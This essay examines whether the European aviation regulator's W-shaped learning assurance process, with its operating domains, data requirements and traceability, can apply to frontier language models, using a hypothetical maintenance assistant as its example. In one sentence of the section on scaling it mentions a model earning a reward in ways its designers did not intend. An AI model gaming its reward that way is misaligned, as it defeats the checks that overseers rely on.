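# Whether EASA's W-shaped learning assurance process scales to frontier AI models

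## EASA's W-shaped process and how a frontier model is built

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the common safety rules for civil aviation in the European Union and approves aircraft designs. Since 2019 its engineers have been working out how to approve equipment that contains machine learning, where developers fit a model to data instead of programming its behaviour. They settled on a development cycle called the W-shaped process, which they built around models with one defined job, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image.

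Companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in a very different way. They train a model on a large part of the public web, refine it in several stages, and then sell it for purposes that customers mostly choose. Aerospace firms already want to use such models. Whether EASA's process can scale to them depends on what each step requires and what evidence a frontier developer could provide.

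### Why aviation engineers trace every line of code

Nobody can test flight software on every input it will meet, so aviation relies on development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors in requirements, design and code. Engineers draw this process as a V. On the left arm, they break down what the aircraft must do into requirements for systems, then for single pieces of hardware and software, until the requirements are detailed enough to code from. On the right arm, they check the work in the opposite order, starting with small units of code against the most detailed requirements, then the assembled software, the system and finally the aircraft. The main standards are ED-79/ARP4754 for systems and ED-12C/DO-178C for software, each with a European and an American number.

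If a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below a set height with its landing gear up, a reviewer can trace that requirement to the few lines of code that compare the height with the threshold, and to the tests that exercise them. The reviewer can also trace code back to requirements. If a line of code has no matching requirement, the developers have to remove it or explain why it is there, since it might do something nobody asked for.

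In a learned component, this tracing breaks down at the parameter values. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised learning as the search for an approximation f̂ to a function f that is too complex to implement directly, using pairs of an input x and a possibly noisy output f(x) + δ. For the runway network, x is an image and f(x) is the runway's location in it. Engineers use a network because nobody can write f down. They can still trace the program that runs the network, since it is ordinary code, but its multiplications and additions would look the same in a network for recognising cats. The parameter values make it a runway detector, and no single parameter can be traced to a requirement. Reviewers also learn little from code coverage, because processing one image runs nearly every line.

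SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write aerospace standards in America and Europe, say their joint committee on machine learning began in 2019. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a statement of concerns about where existing standards do not fit machine learning.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which its concept paper Issue 2 (March 2024) defines as the planned and systematic actions that substantiate, with adequate confidence, that developers have identified and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then satisfy its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. The wording is close to that of the older idea of development assurance, but the errors now lie in the data, the choice of training method, and the gap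 between test performance and performance in service.

### Through the W with a runway detector

The W-shaped process came out of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and addressed questions the first had left open, mainly how to move a trained network onto aircraft hardware, what explainability should mean, and how a network fits into a system safety assessment. Its example was a network that detects other aircraft. Landing guidance is the simpler example to follow through the steps. A network takes images from a forward-facing camera and outputs the runway's position.

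The W consists of two Vs side by side. The first goes down from requirements through data to training, then back up to a check of the trained model. The second goes down to implementing that model on the target computer, then back up to a check of the version that will fly. EASA sets numbered objectives that the applicant (whoever seeks the approval) must meet. For most of them, it also outlines an "anticipated means of compliance", which is one way to meet the objective.

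**Requirements** come first, much as in the V. The applicant specifies what the component must do, how reliably it must do it, and its interfaces and security constraints (DA-02). Two additions are specific to learning. The applicant defines the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of operating conditions, with ranges, in which the component is designed to work (DA-03). For a camera-based system, these might include weather, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The applicant also sets data quality requirements (DA-04), such as those for origin, accuracy, labelling, representativeness and independence between data sets. Experts in the affected system then review all of it for correctness and completeness (DA-07).

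In **data management**, the applicant collects images that match the ODD, labels and cleans them, and divides them into separate training, validation and test sets (DM-01 to DM-07). Many errors at this stage would escape code review. Annotators may mark the runway edge carelessly, or the camera used for the training images may differ from the one on the aircraft. One source may also supply nearly all the images, so that the network learns features peculiar to that source. EASA wants the applicant to trace each data set back to its source through every intermediate operation, and to be able to reproduce each operation.

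**Learning process management** covers the decisions made before training. The applicant records the model architecture, the learning algorithm, the loss function and its link to the performance metrics, the method for setting initial parameters, the training hardware and software, and the performance expected on each data set (LM-01 and LM-02). At this stage the applicant must also provide a quantified bound on how far error in service may exceed measured error (LM-04), and confirm that the system cannot keep learning in operation.

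During **training**, the team fits the model to the training set, measures its performance on the validation set, then adjusts and repeats until performance is good enough. The team keeps the training curves (LM-05) and shows that it can reproduce the training process (LM-07).

The applicant then uses the test set for the first time, in **learning process verification**. The applicant measures the trained model's performance (LM-09), checks that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt its output (LM-12), and tests it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, including on inputs from outside the ODD (LM-13). If the runway network performs badly on snowy approaches, the team can go back and collect more examples of them. But another pass may invalidate the test set, in which case the team needs a new one. Cima and colleagues corrected the first Daedalean report's wording on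 this point because it could be read as allowing the test set to be used in the training loop.

The second V begins with **model implementation**. Engineers freeze the model, remove the parts used only for training, convert it to a format the aircraft's computer can run, and may change its arithmetic to make it faster. They identify each transformation and validate its effect on the model's behaviour (IMP-04). The model then becomes software or hardware, and the ordinary standards apply again, although EASA concedes that its hardware guidance does not yet account for graphics processors.

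**Inference model verification** repeats much of the earlier testing on the converted model. The applicant runs the same test set, checks that the results match the trained model's within a stated tolerance (IMP-06 and IMP-08), and also checks the usual software properties, such as execution time and memory use. Testers then test the component on its target platform, and then inside its subsystem with representative interfaces, which for the landing system would include the real camera (IMP-11).

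The last step below the ordinary system tests is **data and learning verification of verification**. The applicant reviews the whole record to check that the ODD was right, that the test set covered it, and that the tests covered every requirement and every pair of ODD parameters (DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12). The applicant may find, for example, that the set has plenty of night approaches and plenty of rain but almost no rain at night. This audit, with help from EASA's explainability objectives, provides much of the protection against behaviour nobody asked for that the V gets by tracing each line of code to a requirement. The two methods meet at the next step up, where the applicant verifies the component's requirements by traditional means (DA-10).

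EASA assumes throughout that the intended function determines the ODD, the ODD determines the data, and the data determine the model. It also assumes that the applicant ran or can document every step, and that training ends in one frozen model. These assumptions easily hold for a company that trains a runway detector from scratch.

EASA warns in Issue 2 that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives, so even such a company may be unable to meet them all today. EASA also accepts that the generalisation bounds available for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful. It provides separate guidance on safety risk mitigation for the risk that remains when an applicant cannot open the "black box" far enough. It would therefore be unfair to require perfect compliance from a frontier model when no neural network has achieved it.

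### How much rigour, and for which functions

How many of these objectives apply, and how strictly, depends on how bad a failure would be. Aircraft systems are graded by development assurance level (DAL). Level A is for failures with catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no safety effect. Air traffic management has a parallel scale of software assurance levels.

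EASA limits how high on that scale learned components can go. Under Issue 2, it will at first accept supervised learning only in components with no DAL A or B items, which leaves C and below, because operators have little experience with the guidance and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels still lack means of compliance. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, EASA sets the limit at DAL D, partly because it considers generalisation bounds immature. It left reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to a later issue.

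EASA also forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component, although designers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower level for one item by pairing it with an independent one. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters of the draft Issue 3, EASA now proposes relaxing the ban to allow a one-level reduction for systems that demonstrably make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

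Because of these ceilings, any claim that the process covers a model holds only up to a certain assurance level. Clearing a frontier model at DAL D would provide very little evidence that it could be cleared at DAL B.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

None of this is binding law yet. EASA offers Issue 2 as an early view of what it expects to ask for, and says it is not definitive guidance. Issue 2 still has practical force because EASA can refer to it when setting the terms of a particular certification project. In its May 2023 AI Roadmap 2.0, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover.

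EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 108 of the Act brings its requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) into aviation by amending the basic aviation regulation. According to EASA's page on the proposal, the immediate aim is to cover the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies, with a framework that could later extend to others.

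*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) described a three-month consultation, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will adapt the general specifications to individual aviation domains.

The guidance has moved faster than the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason over explicit rules and knowledge) and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and called it the last concept paper planned in the roadmap. On 5 December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still offered only the proposed text, so Issue 2 remains the latest finished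 version.

EASA expects many of the missing means of compliance to come from ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that the SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing. EUROCAE opened a draft for review in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. By June 2026 the expected date had moved to the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

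EASA's W-shaped process has been tried in studies and use cases, but there seems to be no public record of a completed EASA approval for a learned system in a safety-related aircraft function, even for the narrow networks the process was meant for. In an undated report, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois thought that runway overrun alerting might be certified first and traffic detection next, within twelve months.

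### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier developers keep many details to themselves, and the order and mixture of stages differ between companies. The outline is fairly standard, though.

Pretraining comes first and uses an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, often with images and machine-generated text as well. The developers filter this data, remove duplicates and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training uses trillions of tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. The result is a base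 model that continues text plausibly but has no particular job.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good responses, written by people or generated by other models. The model starts to behave like an assistant.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a request x. They then train the assistant to raise its expected score while staying fairly close to its starting version. They commonly do this by maximising E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where π is the assistant in training, π₀ is its starting version, KL measures how much the two differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised.

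More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests, and reward successful attempts. Many of these tasks now involve using tools over many steps. Part of the training material is the model's own output, which does not exist until training is under way.

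The developers then evaluate the model's capabilities and safety, add instructions and filters, and release it, usually as an online service. Updates and replacements follow within months.

This pipeline fits Issue 2 poorly. Pretraining has features of both supervised and unsupervised learning, because the next token works as a label but no annotator supplied or checked it. An authority that classed pretraining as supervised could go up to DAL C, while one that classed it as unsupervised would stop at DAL D. The reinforcement learning stages fall outside Issue 2. So do large language models, which EASA classes as "hybrid AI" and leaves for later issues. Waller's EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, repeat that classification and define hybrid AI as a mixture of machine learning with logic- and knowledge-based methods. This is an odd classification for a model that, on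 its own, contains no explicit knowledge base. Whatever the label, nobody could take a current frontier model through Issue 2 as it stands, however good the evidence.

Proposed Issue 3 seems to remove that formal obstacle. According to mefby, EASA brings generative language models into scope but limits the paper to "artificial narrow intelligence" and says no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence. These positions are easiest to reconcile if narrowness is a property of the application, so that a very general model could still be used in a narrow product.

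The order of work is a deeper difference than the categories. The W-shaped process starts with the function and ends with the model, whereas a frontier developer finishes the model before somebody else decides what function it will serve. If the runway team finds that its model performs poorly in snow, it can collect more data from snowy conditions. If a company building on a frontier model finds that the model handles hydraulic fault codes poorly, it can change the instructions or reference documents it gives the model, and perhaps fine-tune it, but it cannot redo the pretraining.

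### An assistant on a general-purpose model

An avionics supplier could connect a frontier language model to an aircraft's manuals and fault history, so that a mechanic could type in a fault message and get back a likely cause, a procedure and a list of parts. A cockpit version might help a crew compare diversion airports after a system failure. In both cases a person would make the decision and carry it out, so the assistant would belong in the lowest of EASA's levels of authority that involve an end user.

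The industry is already close to this. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reports an Airbus specialist's account of where the company sees the first uses. At EASA's AI conference in Cologne in September, Ryan found a cockpit decision aid called FOR-DEC AI among ten finalists chosen from 50 submissions. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends it to help crews organise information, compare options and see where they are uncertain, while the pilot still makes the decision.

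The mechanic's assistant might not have to go through the full process. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, EASA proposes to base qualification on how the output is used. A tool may need no qualification if people verify its output fully and independently, but it needs qualification in proportion to the risk if someone relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check. The same assistant could therefore be treated differently depending on whether the mechanic confirms every step in the manual or has stopped opening it because the assistant is nearly always right.

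The assistant is less constrained than the runway detector in nearly every respect. Its input can be any sentence a person might type. Its output is free text, which can include a wrong torque value in an otherwise correct procedure. The model inside it can also write poetry and computer code, which no aviation requirement called for.

### What it would mean for the process to scale

People who ask whether the W-shaped process "scales" to frontier AI can mean different things, and an answer to one question may be useless for another.

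On a literal reading, the frontier developer would have to meet EASA's objectives as written for the model itself. It would trace its training data to their origins, show that the data are complete and representative for a defined domain, keep an independent test set, provide generalisation bounds and demonstrate that it can repeat the training. This reading is demanding, but under it a certificate would give some assurance about the model in general, whatever a customer later did with it.

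A reading based on new evidence keeps the objectives and changes the means of compliance. EASA's format allows this because it separates what an applicant must show from how they show it. EASA has also said it expects research and industry standards to refine many of the means. For instance, an applicant might show adequate performance on unseen inputs without using today's generalization bounds. New means could weaken the objective in practice, so any substitute has to support the same conclusion as the evidence it replaces.

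On the bounded reading, the process applies to a defined product, such as the mechanic's assistant, rather than to the frontier model itself. The product has its own requirements, ODD and test data, and limits on what the model's output can affect. The general-purpose model is a part made by someone else, and EASA has rules for bought models that start from this situation. The product's supplier carries the burden of proof without having seen most of the model's training.

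The realistic reading may differ between objectives, depending largely on why a gap exists. If the cause is scale, such as too many documents for anyone to review, money, sampling and automation may narrow the gap. If the gap comes from the training method, for example from a reward that a model can earn in ways its designers did not intend, it calls for new technical methods. If no one has said what the model is for, better evidence about the model will not help much, and someone has to restrict its use.

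## Intended function and operating domain when a model can be used for anything

In aviation, applicants have to say what a system is for before they collect any data. The glossary in Issue 2 does not define "intended function", but the surrounding objectives make EASA's meaning fairly clear. The applicant identifies who will use the system (CO-01), what goals and high-level tasks they will pursue with it (CO-02), and how the users and the system will divide those tasks (CO-04). The intended function is what the system contributes to the tasks. It has to be precise enough for engineers to break it into smaller functions and assign each one to a piece of hardware or software (CO-06).

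This breakdown can make the learned part small. For Daedalean's landing system, EASA lists 22 sub-functions, including capturing the image, filtering the aircraft's estimated position and signalling when the pilot should abandon the landing. The neural network performs two of them, and conventional hardware and software perform the other 20. The network finds the runway in an image and computes the runway's geometry from a cropped part of that image.

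### From operating conditions to requirements

EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, in line with the concept of operations, a document on how people will use it. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the same conditions for the learned component, in the finer detail that data collection needs. It lists parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them.

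Under DA-02, the applicant turns the functions and conditions into requirements for the component. These include the usual functional, safety, security and interface requirements, as well as operational requirements to monitor whether the component is still inside its ODD, detect inputs unlike the training data, and record data for later analysis.

Under DA-03, the applicant should define the ODD's parameters and trace them to any matching parameters of the OD. Brightness and contrast may have no match, since they describe the camera's image, not the flight. The ODD's ranges can be narrower than the OD's if the model performs well enough in only part of the OD. They are occasionally wider, because training on extra conditions improves the model.

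A short ODD for landing guidance might look like this. EASA names most of these parameters in its example but gives no ranges, so the numbers are invented.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Runway type | Asphalt or concrete |
| Time of day | Daylight |
| Visibility | More than 5 km |
| Distance to runway | 500 to 5,000 m |
| Approach angle | 2.5° to 4° |
| Height above runway | Distance × tan(approach angle), so 22 to 350 m overall |
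| Average image brightness | 40 to 220, on a scale from 0 to 255 |

The formula for height expresses a dependency between height and distance. A height of 300 m and a distance of 500 m are each within range, but together they would put the aircraft on a 31° descent, about ten times steeper than a normal approach. An applicant who treated the two as independent would collect or simulate many images that would never occur in operation.

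Each row leads to several requirements. The applicant can use the brightness row, for example, to require training and test images across the whole range, and to require that the system withhold guidance when an image is too dark or too bright. Daedalean's design has sub-functions that monitor the image's characteristics and determine whether to enable the output.

### Why an ODD can stand in for tracing

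According to mefby, EASA's Proposed Issue 3 calls the OD and ODD a "proxy" for the traceability that learned components lack. The proxy is weaker because a reviewer who traces code to a requirement can find out why a program produced an output, while a reviewer with an ODD learns only that the output occurred under conditions the developers had declared, sampled and tested. EASA accepts this because nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and mefby describes EASA's aim as bounded and managed uncertainty.

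The proxy works for the runway detector even though there are far more possible camera images than short questions to a chatbot. The network takes colour images of 512 × 512 pixels with three 8-bit values per pixel, so there are 256^786,432 possible images, a number with about 1.9 million digits. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are only 10^100 possible questions of 20 tokens.

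But nearly all of those images are noise. The images a camera on an aircraft's nose can take depend mostly on a modest number of physical quantities, such as the aircraft's position, the light, the weather and the runway ahead. Engineers can measure these and choose samples across their ranges. An approach at 3.1° should also look much like one at 3.0°, so they can draw conclusions about approaches they never tested.

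Even then, the list of parameters may be incomplete. EASA calls data "novelty" if they fit every declared parameter but would fall outside a properly described ODD, which would have at least one more parameter. An example might be a clear daytime approach seen through a lens smeared with insects. The applicant can analyse such cases and revise the ODD, which is manageable as long as the cases are rare.

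### An attempt at an ODD for the mechanic's assistant

The same exercise is much harder for the mechanic's assistant. Here is an attempt:

| Parameter | Candidate range | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Easy to check, but a question in good English can still be outside the domain |
| Length of question | Up to 500 words | Easy to measure, but nearly irrelevant to whether the answer is right |
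| Aircraft type | One named type | None, if the supplier fixes it in advance |
| Manual | Current revision | None, if the supplier controls the documents |
| Subject | Hydraulic faults | No agreed edge: a brake problem may or may not be hydraulic |
| Completeness of the description | All the relevant facts | Nobody knows which facts are relevant until someone has diagnosed the fault |
| Earlier conversation | ? | No scale on which to set a range |

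Apart from the aircraft type and the manual, the parameters that an engineer can measure have little to do with whether the answer will be correct. The parameters that matter more have no units or agreed limits. Under DA-03's anticipated means of compliance, the parameters should come from industry standards, and the main candidate is the forthcoming ED-324/ARP6983. A standards committee can list the physical quantities that affect a camera, but it isn't clear what it would list for open-ended text.

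Context causes a further problem. If the mechanic types, "Can it wait until Thursday?", the right answer depends on the fault described earlier in the conversation, how much the aircraft will fly before Thursday, and what other equipment is already out of service. The question has the same language, length and aircraft type whether "it" is a reading light or a leaking hydraulic line. Small changes in wording can also matter, since a procedure to follow with the pump running may be dangerous with the pump off. An engineer therefore can't assume that similar questions have similar answers in the way that similar approaches produce similar images.

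EASA foresaw some of this in Issue 2, which notes that some parameters will need a "semantic approach", especially in computer vision, and that ODDs may be harder to characterise for unsupervised learning, which has no labels to help identify the parameters. The same difficulty may apply to pretraining on web text, which also has no human labels.

An applicant could plausibly write an ODD for some language tasks. One use case in Issue 2 is a pilot aid that processes air traffic control radio and suggests a frequency for the pilot to confirm. Controllers mostly use standard phrases, the answer is one of a fixed set of channels, and anyone with the recording can check it. The ODD could include parameters for accents, radio noise and speaking speed. The mechanic's assistant is harder because the range of questions and acceptable answers is so open. The underlying frontier model, with no product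 around it, would have an ODD table with no rows, because its developer hasn't decided what anyone will ask.

### What happens when engineers write ODDs

EASA requires an ODD but doesn't specify how to produce one, so even developers of narrow systems get little help. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried to fill this gap in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They first write the concept of operations using a general standard for requirements engineering. They then define the OD, break down the system's functions, derive the ODD, and use it to help choose the model's inputs. They write the OD and ODD as tables in a fixed format.

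The method was tested on pyCASX, an airborne collision avoidance system. Such systems can look up their advice to pilots in precalculated tables, but the tables are so large that they are hard to store on certified avionics hardware. Engineers can compress the tables with neural networks, with some loss of accuracy. The method produced a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) than earlier ones for the same use.

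This result is useful but modest, since a detailed ODD can still leave out the parameter that matters. Werner and colleagues also say that their method covers only some of EASA's objectives and can't support a complete assurance case. Collision avoidance is about as favourable a test as one could choose, because the inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, and the original table provides the answer that the network should reproduce.

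The earlier aviation work they cite comes from air traffic management, collision avoidance and unmanned aircraft. Nobody appears to have published a large language model's ODD with parameters and ranges in the form EASA wants. Carmakers are further ahead with automated driving, where standard taxonomies help engineers identify the relevant conditions, although their "ODD" describes the whole vehicle's conditions and so is closer to EASA's OD. A similar taxonomy of maintenance questions for one aircraft type may be possible, but one covering everything people might ask a frontier model seems far less realistic.

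### The argument that there is nothing to assure

Some people would conclude from all this that the W-shaped process cannot apply to general-purpose models even in principle. In its strictest form, the argument runs:

1. Assurance is always relative to an intended function.
2. An intended function needs a bounded domain.
3. A general-purpose model has no bounded domain.
4. So there is nothing about such a model to assure.

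The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf is closely associated with the concern behind this argument. In 2023 she proposed building risk assessments of AI systems around an operational design domain (ODD), an idea she took from automated driving. But she offered the ODD as a remedy for that concern, so the argument's strict conclusion goes further than her proposal.

EASA comes close to the strict conclusion when it limits Proposed Issue 3 to narrow AI. Mefby quotes EASA as saying that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Mefby describes narrow systems as ones that developers build for specific jobs in defined contexts, and a frontier model can fit that description only as part of a product.

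A change in the definition of AI makes the restriction to narrow systems more important. In Issue 2, EASA used the European Commission's draft definition, which referred to "human-defined objectives". Proposed Issue 3 uses the definition in the final AI Act, which allows a system's objectives to be implicit. The definition therefore no longer requires a person to have stated what the system is for, so the restriction has to ensure that instead.

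In aviation, it is hard to dispute that assurance is relative to a function. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA described AI assurance as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". Some properties are desirable whatever the function. For instance, the program that runs a model shouldn't crash, but it can run flawlessly while the model gives bad advice.

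The inference from an intended function to a bounded operating domain is weaker. EASA links the two, and its definition of the operating domain draws on older guidance about the full environment in which a system must operate, "given its intended function". But aviation already relies on parts with no particular purpose. An operating system can host almost any program, and a compiler can translate any valid one. Engineers can check these parts because a specification determines the correct result for each permitted input. Engineers therefore need a way to tell right results from wrong ones, and limiting the uses is only one way to get it.

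Checking outputs against a specification can help assure some of a frontier model's work. If a model writes mathematical proofs and a separate program checks each one, engineers can rely on the accepted proofs without knowing in advance which theorems people will choose. This doesn't extend to frontier models in general, because no specification determines the right response to an arbitrary request. For example, there is rarely a program that can check advice to a mechanic.

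A general-purpose model, as its developer sells it, has no bounded domain. Usage policies prohibit some applications but leave nearly everything else open. However, at least some products built on the model do have a bounded domain, because EASA assigns functions to the system first and to its components afterwards.

### Ways to supply the missing boundary

A supplier could leave the inputs open and list the outcomes that must never happen. For the mechanic's assistant, the list might include giving a torque value that is absent from the current manual and advising the release of an aircraft with a required item out of service. This approach should appeal to safety engineers, who already start from possible failures and their effects. A conventional program could enforce the torque rule by comparing each number with the manual.

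However, an assistant that refuses every request would satisfy any list of prohibitions, so the supplier would still need the functional requirements in DA-02. The list also covers only harms that somebody thought of and that a checker can recognise. A missing step is harder to catch than a wrong number, and a genuine torque value is dangerous if it belongs to a different bolt. For some providers of air navigation services, EU rules require evidence that a changed system will behave *only* as specified. A list of prohibitions can't provide that evidence, because it permits everything that isn't on it.

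Another option is to define the domain by families of tasks, such as finding a procedure, summarising an aircraft's fault history, or judging whether a repair can wait. This fits EASA's concept of operations quite well, because EASA already asks, in CO-04, for scenarios that cover the high-level tasks, including scenarios where the system is not performing as expected. Each family could have its own test questions and pass mark.

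The supplier gives up most of the ODD's precision here. Questions within a family can differ greatly in difficulty, and real requests often mix families. Overall accuracy also depends on how people use the product. Suppose the assistant answers 99% of procedure questions correctly but only 70% of questions about delaying a repair. If 5% of requests are about delays and the rest are about procedures, overall accuracy is about 97.6%. If mechanics come to trust the assistant and the share of delay questions rises to 30%, accuracy falls to 90.3%, although the model hasn't changed. EASA's definition of an ODD includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, so the supplier would have to predict the mix of requests and keep checking it in service.

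Bounding the application instead of the model is the most promising reply, because it keeps DA-02 and DA-03 closest to their original form. In its September paper, EASA already suggests that authorities ask applicants which task a system supports, which decisions it may influence, where its domain ends and what people should not use it for. Companies are exploring applications of about this scope. EASA reported that, at one of its events, the Lufthansa Group discussed its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model.

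People can still type other things into a product called a troubleshooting assistant. The supplier could add a filter that rejects requests outside the domain. The filter is easier to test than the assistant because it only outputs yes or no, but it also has to handle any text, including difficult cases such as "Can it wait until Thursday?"

A stricter design would replace the text box with menus, making the ODD a set of finite lists. With 400 fault codes, six aircraft variants and three kinds of request, there would be 7,200 combinations, and a supplier could test every one. But mechanics could no longer describe a burning smell or a noise that occurs only in the climb, and describing such symptoms is much of the reason for using a language model. The supplier could keep some flexibility by letting mechanics describe symptoms freely and having the model propose fault codes for them to confirm,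 though the free-text part would still lack a proper ODD.

Under any of these designs, the assurance would cover only one product. Another company using the same model for crew scheduling or flight planning would have to define its own function and domain and gather its own evidence. The model's other abilities would remain in the product unless the supplier found a way to switch them off.

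## Complete, representative and traceable data at the scale of the web

An applicant with a written ODD can work out what data it needs, and an authority can check whether the applicant collected that data. Frontier developers gather their text before anyone has written an ODD, so EASA's data requirements that depend on one can't be applied. Other requirements carry over to trillions of words better than might be expected.

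### What EASA asks of data

Four of the data quality requirements in DA-04 matter most here.

EASA considers a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and the applicant's own requirements define "sufficiently". If the runway detector's ODD includes concrete runways and every image shows asphalt, the set is incomplete. A set is representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those of the inputs in service. If half the images show concrete runways but only one landing in ten will be on concrete, the set may be complete but isn't representative.

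Accuracy is how closely a recorded value matches the true one. A label that puts the runway's corner 20 pixels from its real position is inaccurate, even if the images cover the ODD well. Some wrong values are hard to spot because they look normal. EASA calls these "inliers" and gives the example of a Fahrenheit temperature recorded as Celsius.

Data is traceable if a team can follow each item back to its origin through reproducible steps. If the runway team learns that one camera was faulty but can't tell which images came from it, the data isn't traceable, even if most of the images are fine.

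Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one landing approach in a thousand is in thick haze, a representative set of 10,000 images has about ten hazy ones, which is too few to learn much from. Adding 500 more hazy images makes the set more complete but less representative.

### Counting cells

EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each as one way to check completeness. Every operating parameter is a dimension, and the applicant decides how finely to divide it.

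The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten bins each give 10^10 cells. A camera that took one image a second, each in a new cell, would need about 317 years to fill them.

LM-16 is less demanding because it requires coverage only of all *pairs* of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, so there are 4,500 cells to cover. Each image counts towards 45 cells, so about 120 well-chosen images could in principle cover them all, though a real test should use many more. However, pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach. Covering all triples would mean covering 120,000 cells.

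The cells are hard to define for web text. One option is to treat each possible sequence of tokens as a cell. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 possible pairs of neighbouring tokens, the same number as in the full runway grid. A corpus of six trillion tokens would average 600 examples per pair. For sequences of three tokens there are 10^15 cells, and the corpus couldn't reach even 1% of them. But most of the empty cells would be gibberish that nobody needs to cover, so the count is a poor measure of completeness.

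Sorting documents by subject is more sensible. *Organize the Web* (2025), by Alexander Wettig and colleagues, classifies web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations. A large crawl can easily include pages for every combination, but a million pages of transport tutorials may include nothing about the hydraulic pump on one type of aircraft.

EASA's checks for representativeness have a similar problem. For simple quantities such as brightness, an applicant can use standard statistical tests to compare distributions. For images, EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended domain. An engineer could build one for questions about hydraulic faults, but for a general-purpose model it isn't clear what text would fall outside the intended domain.

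So the open-ended purpose is a bigger obstacle than the amount of text. The mechanic's assistant could have useful cells, such as combinations of fault code and aircraft variant, even though its model was trained on trillions of tokens.

### Experience with narrow data sets

Even for narrow models, assessing a data set still depends partly on judgement. EASA started the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project to find practical ways of meeting some of the harder objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between May 2022 and May 2024. According to the project's closing slides (EASA, 2024), the team found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing.

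One method, principal component analysis, reduces the data to two or three dimensions so they can be plotted. The hope is that a complete and representative set will fill the plot evenly. The team tried this on the lookup tables of a collision avoidance system for drones, which are complete by construction. The plot still showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance, so an uneven plot doesn't prove that data are missing.

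The team also plotted photographs of aircraft damage before and after adding altered copies, a common way to enlarge a data set. The points became denser, which the team interpreted as better completeness, but covered a smaller area, which it interpreted as worse representativeness. In a separate test, the overall pattern of the network's internal activations did not change, and the team concluded that the model wasn't learning from the extra images.

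Ready-made software helped find suspicious items. Of the 3,659 training photographs of dents, it flagged 284 as blurry and 143 as near duplicates. It couldn't make up for having only 28 training photographs of lightning damage. The slides recommend such tools for reducing the cost of human examination but say they cannot replace it.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the project's final summary, that more than fifteen factors influence completeness and representativeness, and that no method they tested isolated even a few of them. They call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and say it needs rigorous expert analysis. They still found the results encouraging overall and dismissed few methods.

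This reliance on experts is workable for a runway detector, because someone who knows approaches and cameras can look through the images and notice that none show low sun. Nobody has comparable knowledge of everything on the web. According to EASA's slides, each combination of task and data set also needs its own tailored assessment, and a general-purpose model has no final list of tasks.

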